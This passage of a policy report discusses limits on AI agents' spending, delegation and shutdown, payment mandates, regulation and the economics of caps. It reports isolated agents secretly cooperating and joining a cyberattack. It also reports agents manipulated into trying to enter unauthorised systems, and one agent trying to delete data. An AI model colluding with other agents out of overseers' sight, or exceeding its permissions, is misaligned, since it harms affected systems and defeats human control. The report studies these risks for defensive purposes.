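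The accounts also don't track what happens beyond the gateway. An agent that sends an outside email spends 0.78, whatever the recipient does next. If the recipient is another company's agent, it acts with its own permissions and budget. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how far a company's control reaches. A company can govern all the agents in its own system. On a platform shared by several companies, each company depends on rules they have agreed on. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. Muruaga's system fits the first setting, and could extend to the second if the companies agreed on common scores and a common gateway.

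### Where to put the counter

A limit can sit in the model's training, in the software around the model, with the provider of a tool or payment service, or with the cloud host that runs the machines. Each can count different things:

| Where the limit sits | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training | Nothing reliably, though the model may learn to avoid some actions | What other copies of the model are doing |
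| Software around the model | Tool calls, subagents and spending in the deployer's own system | Other companies' agents, and actions that bypass the software |
| Tool or payment provider | Every request or payment through its service, whichever agent sent it | Activity at other providers |
| Cloud host | Machines, running time and network traffic for each customer | The meaning of an action, and agents on other hosts |

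Training is the weakest place for a numerical limit. A model's only input is the text in its context, so when 1,000 copies each pay out $100, no copy can take the other 999 payments into account. Instructions have the same weakness, and Muruaga points out that a model can also ignore an instruction such as "always ask before deleting", whereas a gateway can block the deletion whatever the model does.

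The software around the model is the natural place to limit delegation. It gives the most detailed view of the agents' activity, since it passes on every tool call and records which agent started which. But the deployer controls this software and can loosen the limits when they become inconvenient. A payment provider's limit still applies if the deployer does this, and it also covers agents the deployer has forgotten about.

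The best place for the final count is therefore the payment provider for money and the file storage service for leaked files. A cloud host can't tell a good payment from a bad one, but it can switch off every machine on a customer's account, so it is more useful for stopping agents than for setting fine-grained limits.

### Spending mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a working example of limits outside the agent. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are still developing the specification. The version described here is 0.2.

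A customer who wants an agent to shop unattended signs an open mandate, which sets conditions without fixing the final purchase. The agent later chooses a purchase, signs a closed mandate for it with its own key and presents both mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the customer's wallet, or whichever service supplies the payment details, to check the purchase against every condition that applies to it. Ordinary code, not a language model, must do the checking. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a condition that the code does not recognise counts as failed, so an older checker can't approve a purchase by ignoring a new kind of limit.

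AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the main limits on spending:

| Limit | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of each payment | The number of payments |
| Recurrence | How often and how many times the agent may pay | The size of each payment |
| Budget | Total spending under one mandate | Spending under the customer's other mandates |
| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money | How much they receive |
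| Execution date | When the agent may pay | How much it pays in that time |

The budget limits total spending. If $950 of a $1,000 budget is already spent, the checker must refuse a $60 payment even if it is within the amount range. Citigroup's London desk had no such limit.

The budget has no time period, however. A customer who wants to allow $300 a month for groceries, spread over several purchases, would need a separate $300 mandate for each month, valid only for that month. The specification is also unclear about units. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and it does not state whether the budget is in cents or dollars. A developer who enters 20,000 to mean $200 could authorise $20,000 if the checker interprets the number as dollars.

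AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions from an attacker. The designers therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker. Even so, they rely partly on the shopping agent's own software to prevent double spending. The specification makes this the job of the agent's "non-deterministic" part, which uses a language model and must not sign an overlapping purchase under the same mandate until it has received receipts rejecting the earlier ones. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that ordinary code could check each purchase before the agent signs it. Wallets, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. A required check at the wallet would be safer, because the company that runs the agent might make a mistake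 in its own software.

Products can also lag behind the specification. Farigate, whose software checks these mandates, records AP2's budget and recurrence limits but still lists enforcing running totals as future work.

The aggregation problem returns when one customer signs several mandates. AP2 allows a single user credential to authorise many agents, but its budget rule only adds up spending within each mandate. Ten agents with valid mandates for $1,000 each can therefore spend $10,000 in total. AP2 also leaves the transfer of a mandate from one shopping agent to another outside its scope, so it has nothing yet like Muruaga's shrinking permissions.

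The card networks have related schemes. Visa describes payment credentials that are each usable by only one agent, and PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reports that customers can set spending limits. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* is an openly published specification for proving what a customer authorised, designed to work with different wallets and other payment networks. Mastercard labels it a draft, version 0.1.

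EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, has drafted a shared service where payment companies could register a customer's instructions and look them up later. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* illustrates the need for it with the example of a $300 monthly grocery limit. If an agent has made three purchases of $70, a fourth of $100 would bring the total to $310. The card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong, so only someone with a record of the first three purchases would notice the breach.

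Card issuers are well placed to limit each customer's total spending through agents, because they see every payment on a card, whichever agent made it. An ordinary credit limit already works this way, although it is usually far higher than anyone would choose for a shopping agent. A customer with five cards would still have five separate limits.

### Linking agents to an owner

A combined limit on an owner's agents works only if providers know who owns each agent. Every agent needs a key that identifies it and a signed link from that key to a person or company. Subagents need the same link, even when another company runs them. Someone also has to check the owner's identity, or one person could open 50 accounts and receive 50 allowances. Providers also need a shared record of what all the owner's agents have done.

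Current schemes cover parts of this problem. An AP2 mandate connects the customer's approval to one agent's key, but AP2 leaves other systems to determine which agents a shop should trust. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* address that question and are meant to help merchants tell approved agents from malicious bots. Visa vets the agents and gives each approved agent its own signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

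A key of this kind lets a shop recognise an approved agent, but the shop may still not know that 100 approved agents all work for one buyer. Suppose a ticket seller allows four tickets per customer, and a reseller sends 100 approved agents. The agents can buy 400 tickets unless the seller can link them to the reseller. If the reseller splits the agents among ten companies it owns, the seller would also need to know who owns those companies.

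A common identifier for each owner would make counting easier, but it would also let shops and payment companies track customers across the internet. AP2 requires agents to reveal only the conditions that apply to a purchase, which protects privacy but gives each checker less information for calculating the total. A single wallet could address both problems by keeping the total and reporting only whether a payment fits within the limit, but the customer would have to trust that wallet with the full record.

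A record of delegation also has to be useful to people. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that the record should show what someone authorised and under what conditions, and that people should be able to trace the chain of authority back to a human. With 1,000 subagents, an investigator might learn very little from a list of hand-offs alone, even a complete one.

Ownership records do not help when agents belonging to many different owners share a fault. If 1,000 unrelated customers each run one agent on the same faulty model, every owner's total looks normal. Only a service that they all use, such as a payment processor or the company that supplies the model, can see the combined effect. It could limit total traffic from agents on that model, but it would turn away some customers whose agents were working properly.

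### How many agents, and for how long

A deployer can also cap how many agents run at once, limit how long each can run, and build a shutdown that reaches every subagent.

A ceiling on the number of agents running at once stops delegation from growing too wide. *Overlaying Governance* includes a limit on how many times agents may pass a task on, but that restricts only the length of the chain. If every agent starts ten subagents, three hand-offs produce 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 subagents. A ceiling of 100 agents at a time would stop this growth during the second hand-off. It would also limit how many agents a sudden fault could hit at once.

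A time limit on an agent restricts how long it can do harm if it is forgotten or compromised. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last one hour. But time limits do not cap total spending if each expired agent is replaced by one with a new budget. Suppose a company runs 100 agents at a time, replaces each after an hour and gives every new agent $100. Over a day it runs 2,400 agents, which together can spend $240,000. The budget therefore has to be set for the job or the owner, so that what one agent spends counts against what its replacement can spend.

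A shutdown has to reach subagents because they may keep working after their parent stops. The deployer could keep a register of which agent started which and send a stop command to each, but a missing entry would leave an agent running. A safer method is to issue permissions that expire after a few minutes unless the system renews them. An agent missing from the register then loses its access without a stop command.

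How quickly all the agents stop depends on how they renew their permissions. Suppose permissions last five minutes and each subagent renews through its parent. After the owner stops the first agent, its subagents may continue for five minutes, their subagents for ten, and the next generation for fifteen. If every agent instead renews with one central service, all of them lose access within five minutes, but an outage of that service would also stop every agent, including those in the middle of useful work.

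The owner can withdraw the access it has granted another firm to files and accounts that the owner controls. It can't switch off that firm's machines or recall data that the firm's agent has already copied.

### When separate agents start to cooperate

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research helped to conduct, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 of them joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

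Limits on single agents depend on those agents not delegating, multiplying or acting together. If each agent may examine only a small part of a system, the limit protects the whole system only if the agents can't combine what they find. Stopping one agent for breaking a rule also achieves less if the others already have its results.

A deployer can prepare for agents acting together by setting some limits on their combined activity. If 1,200 agents may each send 100 requests an hour to outside websites, the deployer should assume that all 120,000 requests could go to the same site. It should cap the agents' combined traffic to any one site and enforce that cap where traffic leaves its network.

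## Who sets limits on AI agents today, and what do the limits cost?

As of December 2026, none of the main rules and guidelines for AI agents directly caps amplification, meaning the number of payments, messages or subagents that one instruction may lead to. The nearest binding rule covers US securities trading, where brokers must block orders above limits they choose themselves. Elsewhere, authorities mostly recommend restricting what agents can access and leave the details to companies. Those companies bear a limit's drawbacks directly, while other people would suffer part of the damage it prevents.

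| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Binding on brokers | Automatic checks on every order, including orders from AI agents |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with some duties delayed | Risk assessment, records and human oversight, depending on the use and the model |
| FSB's sound practices | Voluntary | Boundaries on what agents do in financial firms |
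| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Limits on agents' autonomy and access |
| US bank supervisors' questions | Information-gathering | Answers about boundaries, monitoring and shutdown |
| Google DeepMind's market design | Research proposal | Circuit breakers, quotas, charges and deposits |

### Binding law and voluntary guidance

The EU AI Act sets rules for particular uses of AI and for the most capable models. For high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, it requires risk management, automatic record-keeping and human overseers who can stop the system. The EU has moved to delay many of these requirements until December 2027. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

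The EU AI Act already requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The term covers large-scale harm from such a model, which is broader than the failure of a whole system. The Act presumes that a model poses these risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold determines which companies have these duties but does not limit what an agent may do.

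The FSB is more specific about agents. In June 2026 it published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, firms should define which actions are prohibited or need human approval, and restrict an agent's access to outside systems until they are confident that it operates safely. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes stricter advice for agents that move money. One or two people should approve any transaction above a threshold value, and firms should restrict agents' access to payment systems and record every transaction.

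This is close to a ceiling on each action, so a firm would still need to add its own limit on the total.

The FSB (2026) said that the practices were not an international standard and that it had not developed them to address the newest risks from frontier models. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version, published on October 15, is still voluntary. It covers agents, documentation and outside suppliers in more detail than the draft did. It also describes tests at a large life insurer, where people could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

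Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary too and sets no maximum for agents' autonomy or access. Payment protocols such as AP2 let customers set a budget, but they are technical specifications that companies choose whether to adopt. The market-wide guardrails that Breeden suggested for AI trading are still a question for research.

### What bank supervisors have asked

US bank regulators revised their guidance on managing models in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Response to Consultation*, by Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, describes a widening gap between the use of agents and their supervision. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from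 the federal agencies. Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that supervisors already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely and can do more without new rules.

Supervisors began asking banks harder questions about AI in the autumn. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the effort. CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, reported that three US agencies had asked banks whether they set clear boundaries for AI systems, how they monitor and approve the systems' actions, and whether they could shut down an autonomous system quickly. The agencies focused on agents used in cybersecurity and also asked how much banks depend on outside suppliers.

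The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) focused on recovery, including backups that are completely separate from a bank's main systems. None of these authorities had issued a mandatory new rule on agents by mid-October. The ECB had set one firm deadline, telling banks to fix AI-related gaps in their cyber defences by October 31, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026). The order covered the European units of four large US banks.

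### JPMorgan's case for flexibility

JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, accepts the need for limits but opposes a uniform set of them. The bank describes controls it is building for more advanced agents. It suggests forbidding agents from taking some actions and requiring one or two human approvals for others, depending on how serious and reversible each action is and how visible it is outside the firm. It also recommends circuit breakers that can pause or restrict an agent or withdraw its access. The bank says firms should check whether an agent can recognise that a service is failing and avoid "repeated or compounding retries", the problem that Google's retry budget addresses.

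The bank wants the FSB to offer "illustrative practices, rather than fixed technical requirements". It argues that agents differ greatly in what they can access and that many controls are still immature. Both points are fair, because an agent that summarises research should not have the same limits as one that sends payments, and a rule requiring a particular piece of software could soon be out of date.

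JPMorganChase is stricter about its suppliers. It asks policymakers to expect outside technology companies to maintain minimum controls and share enough information with their customers, because a bank may be unable to check a rented agent on its own. The bank's own customers and trading partners can't inspect its agents either, so the same argument supports minimum controls on banks.

### What developers do in practice

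*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on reducing the risks of AI agents. Each interview lasted about an hour. The developers chose a risk their team had tried to reduce and listed its causes, its consequences and their controls for both.

| Control | Developers who described it |
|---|---|
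| Fixed workflows, responses or output formats | 15 |
| Checks on the agent's work, often by another AI model | 14 |
| Filters on the data going in or out | 11 |
| Restrictions on data access and combinations of tools | 9 |
| Fewer or more narrowly defined tools | 8 |
| Human approval or revision of the agent's actions | 7 |
| Easier or narrower goals | 5 |
| Time or budget limits that stop a task | 3 |

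Only the last row is clearly a numerical cap on how much an agent does. Developers focused mostly on restricting the kinds of things an agent could do, which limits the damage it can cause, and on checking the quality of its work. More of them may have used numerical caps without mentioning it.

Ordinary code that stops an agent after 100 payments works the same way every time, but many of those checks may not. Seventeen of the 35 worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls were themselves AI models, and one said that such a control introduces "another point of failure".

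Twenty-two developers said that controls increased engineering work, 12 described a trade-off with the agent's performance, and six mentioned the cost of extra computing. Ten said that risk work competed with business priorities. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Thirteen found the available controls immature, and ten struggled to assess the risks.

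All the developers worked for one company and described their own practice, so the counts are a poor guide to the industry. Lee and colleagues also recruited people with experience of addressing these risks, so teams that have never tried to reduce them may have even fewer controls.

### Google DeepMind's market for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider the possibility that very general abilities will first appear in a network of agents, none of which has them alone. They argue that checking each agent individually would then not be enough. They propose that agents trade services in a controlled market, with monitored gateways separating it from the open internet and real financial systems. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an identifier linked to its legal owner.

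The market would have circuit breakers that respond in stages. Monitoring software would look for signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents producing new tools unusually fast. At first, the circuit breakers would raise transaction costs or limit the rate of requests for the affected agents or part of the market. In a more serious case, they would pause all non-essential activity until someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Responding in stages would avoid some of the harm from stopping everyone at once.

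Quotas would apply only after an agent crossed a threshold. If it created new agents too quickly, or its success rate on test tasks suddenly jumped, the system could isolate it and strictly limit its resources. This would leave most agents free of quotas in normal times, but it would work only if the growth were detected early enough. A permanent ceiling on new agents would not depend on early detection.

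Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a small charge on each interaction between agents. Agents can flood others with offers or requests because messages cost almost nothing to send. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends 200 messages to complete a job would pay 20 cents, while one that sends 10 million would pay $10,000. In another version, agents would pay more to add text to a shared database if it mostly repeated what was already there, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone.

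Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would have to place a deposit with a third party. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. The overseer could make mistakes or be manipulated, so the agent's owner would presumably need a way to appeal.

These designs are for a future market. Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of them and give no values for the thresholds, charges or deposits. The separation from real financial systems would also be hard to maintain, as they acknowledge, because agents are valuable mainly for what they can do in the outside world.

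### When is a fixed limit better than a price?

A charge lets each firm decide which actions are worth paying for, while a cap fixes the number of actions and lets the cost of meeting that limit vary. Suppose every unwanted message takes one cent's worth of its recipient's attention. A charge of one cent per message is about right however many messages agents want to send, but a cap might block a message worth $5 to save its recipient one cent.

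Suppose that a payment processor fails if it receives more than a million payments an hour. A regulator sets a charge that should keep traffic at 800,000 an hour. On the busiest shopping day of the year, making a payment is worth more than usual, so agents pay the charge and send 1.2 million in an hour, and the processor fails. A cap of one million an hour would have prevented the failure.

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the general condition in 1974. In a simple version, where firms always use their whole allowance under a cap, the advantage of a charge over a cap is

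σ² × (*c* − *d*) / (2*c*²)

Here *c* is how fast the value of one more action falls as a firm takes more of them, and *d* is how fast the damage from one more action rises. The variance σ² is the regulator's uncertainty about how much firms value these actions. With σ² = 100 and *c* = 2, a charge is better than a cap by 12.5 units if *d* = 1, but worse by 25 if *d* = 4. A cap is better when damage rises steeply, as it does near the point where a system fails or a branching ratio passes one.

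AI agents are a second reason to use caps, because a charge only works on someone who responds to it. Knight Capital's faulty program lost about $115 on each trade, far more than any plausible charge, and kept trading. The prospect of such a loss can persuade a firm to build better controls, but it can't stop a program that is already out of control. A charge also doesn't deter an attacker using a stolen account, because the attacker doesn't pay it.

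Liability also works mainly by influencing what a firm does before anything goes wrong. It leaves the choice of controls to the firm, which knows its own agents best, and requires payment only if they cause harm. But a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose a start-up worth $1 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $10,000. A control that halves the chance would prevent $250,000 of expected damage a year but save the owners only $5,000.

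A compulsory reserve or deposit ensures that there is money to pay for harm. A deposit deters deliberate harm if the chance of losing it, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain. An owner who could gain $10,000 per agent and has a 50% chance of being caught would need to deposit more than $20,000 per agent. For 1,000 agents, that would tie up $20 million, which few small companies have. If a cap limits the gain to $100 per agent, a deposit of just over $200 per agent is enough.

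Shared faults are harder to cover. Suppose 10,000 agents each contribute $100 to an insurance pool, and a fault costs $5,000. If 1% of the agents fail independently, the losses are $500,000 and the $1 million pool can pay. If a faulty model makes all the agents fail together, the losses are $50 million. Reserves therefore work better with a cap that keeps the largest shared loss no bigger than the pool.

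### The case against caps

Amplification is often the reason for using an agent. The FSB describes a large bank where an agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, drawing on a system that monitors more than 80 million signals a day. A person approves each new rule, which the bank can then apply across its card payments. The Asian Banker reports that the system helped cut fraud losses by more than 20%. Because a rule can apply so widely, a bad one could block many honest customers, but capping each rule at 1,000 payments would remove most of the benefit.

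Caps can also favour attackers, who have no reason to obey them. Suppose an intruder is spreading through a company with 10,000 computers, and the company's security agent can disconnect only 100 an hour. Disconnecting them all would take over four days. A delay meant to prevent an accident can cause a larger loss, as with urgent security patches. The FSB itself notes that advanced models are shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack.

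Careful companies may lose business to careless ones, which Tomašev and colleagues describe as adverse selection. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, customers who can't see the difference in safety will choose a cheaper agent. Strict caps in one country might also push the work abroad, much as borrowing has grown outside regulated banks.

The most troubling objection to caps is that they can make people less careful. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each of which could lose $10,000, for a maximum loss of $1 million. It caps each agent's losses at $1,000, feels safe, dismisses some of the staff who check the agents' work, and expands to 2,000 agents. The maximum loss is now $2 million, but an inspector who looked only at the limit on each agent would see an improvement.

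### Limits that loosen with a good record

Some of these costs come from setting a cap in the wrong place. A bank can limit how many payments a new fraud rule may block in its first hour, then lift the limit once staff have seen the results. A company can let its security agent disconnect any number of computers, since they can be reconnected later, but cap how many it may erase. The exception has to be limited to particular actions, because an attacker who takes over the agent could use it too.

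A cap can also start low and rise as the agent builds a good record. If an agent has completed *n* actions without harm, and each has the same independent chance of causing harm, then with 95% confidence that chance is below about 3/*n*. A retailer that will accept an average of one bad refund a day could therefore allow *n*/3 refunds daily. After 300 clean refunds, the limit would be 100 a day, and after 3,000 it would be 1,000, so the cap would hold back a reliable agent only briefly.

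An agent's good record is weak evidence of how it would behave during an attack, and the record may no longer apply after a model update. Someone could also behave well to earn a high limit and then exploit it. The cap should therefore never exceed a loss that the company, and any system it depends on, could survive. This also answers the objection about careless expansion, because the cap applies to all agents together and adding more would not raise it.

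Certification can answer the objection that limits put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge higher prices, with regular retesting as the tests improve. Suppose an agent without limits costs $10 per job and a certified one costs $11. If the certificate shows that the limits save the customer $2 per job in expected losses, the customer should choose the certified agent. The certificate also has to show that the limits are connected to the system that takes the actions. Knight Capital had a position limit that was not connected to the system sending its orders.

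Certification fails when the losses fall on someone other than the customer. If the limits prevent $2 of damage per job but the customer would bear only 50 cents of it, the customer will choose the cheaper agent, even with perfect information.

### When others bear part of the damage

A firm that considers only its own profit will adopt a limit if

its share of the prevented damage × the prevented damage > the cost of the limit

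Suppose a cap would cost a firm $60,000 a year in lost business and prevent $200,000 of expected damage. The cap is worthwhile overall. But if only 20% of the damage would fall on the firm, the cap saves the firm only $40,000, so the firm will refuse it. The firm would accept the cap only if its share of the damage were more than 30%.

The IBM interviews suggest that developers face this problem in practice. They prioritized risks to their product's performance, its adoption or the company's legal compliance, and paid less attention to more distant harm. Fifteen of the 35 described having limited responsibility for risks that came from parts built by other teams or that they considered outside their role. Eleven ranked risks partly by the legal or financial consequences of breaking a rule, so shared rules can change what developers work on.

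Better Markets makes the same argument about banks. It warns that firms may treat a voluntary "menu" of practices as approval of whatever they already do, and that no firm can see the risk that arises when many of them act alike. Its example is a cryptocurrency crash in October 2025 that forced the sale of about $19.3 billion of positions, which it blames on simultaneous selling by algorithms. Forced sales on that scale also require heavy borrowing, so the crash is as much a warning about leverage as about algorithms that act alike.

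Common rules are therefore most useful where an agent's mistakes can spread to others, as in payments, securities trading and shared computer services. A retailer that risks only its own money on mistaken refunds can choose its own limit. But the firms that use a payment processor can't each work out a safe limit, because it depends on how much the others send. Someone who can see the total has to set each firm's limit and lower it as more firms join.

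Such a rule should depend on what the agent can do, regardless of the firm's size. Better Markets warns that lighter rules for small firms could excuse risky uses, and that some of the fastest and least supervised adoption is happening outside banks. Applying the rule to every firm that uses the same service would also stop careless firms from gaining an advantage over their local competitors, though not over firms abroad that use other services.

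A regulator could still give JPMorganChase much of the flexibility it wants. A rule could cap the total loss that a firm's agents may impose on others and require the firm to show in a test that its systems stop the agents at that cap. The firm could then choose its own software, approval steps and limits for each agent.
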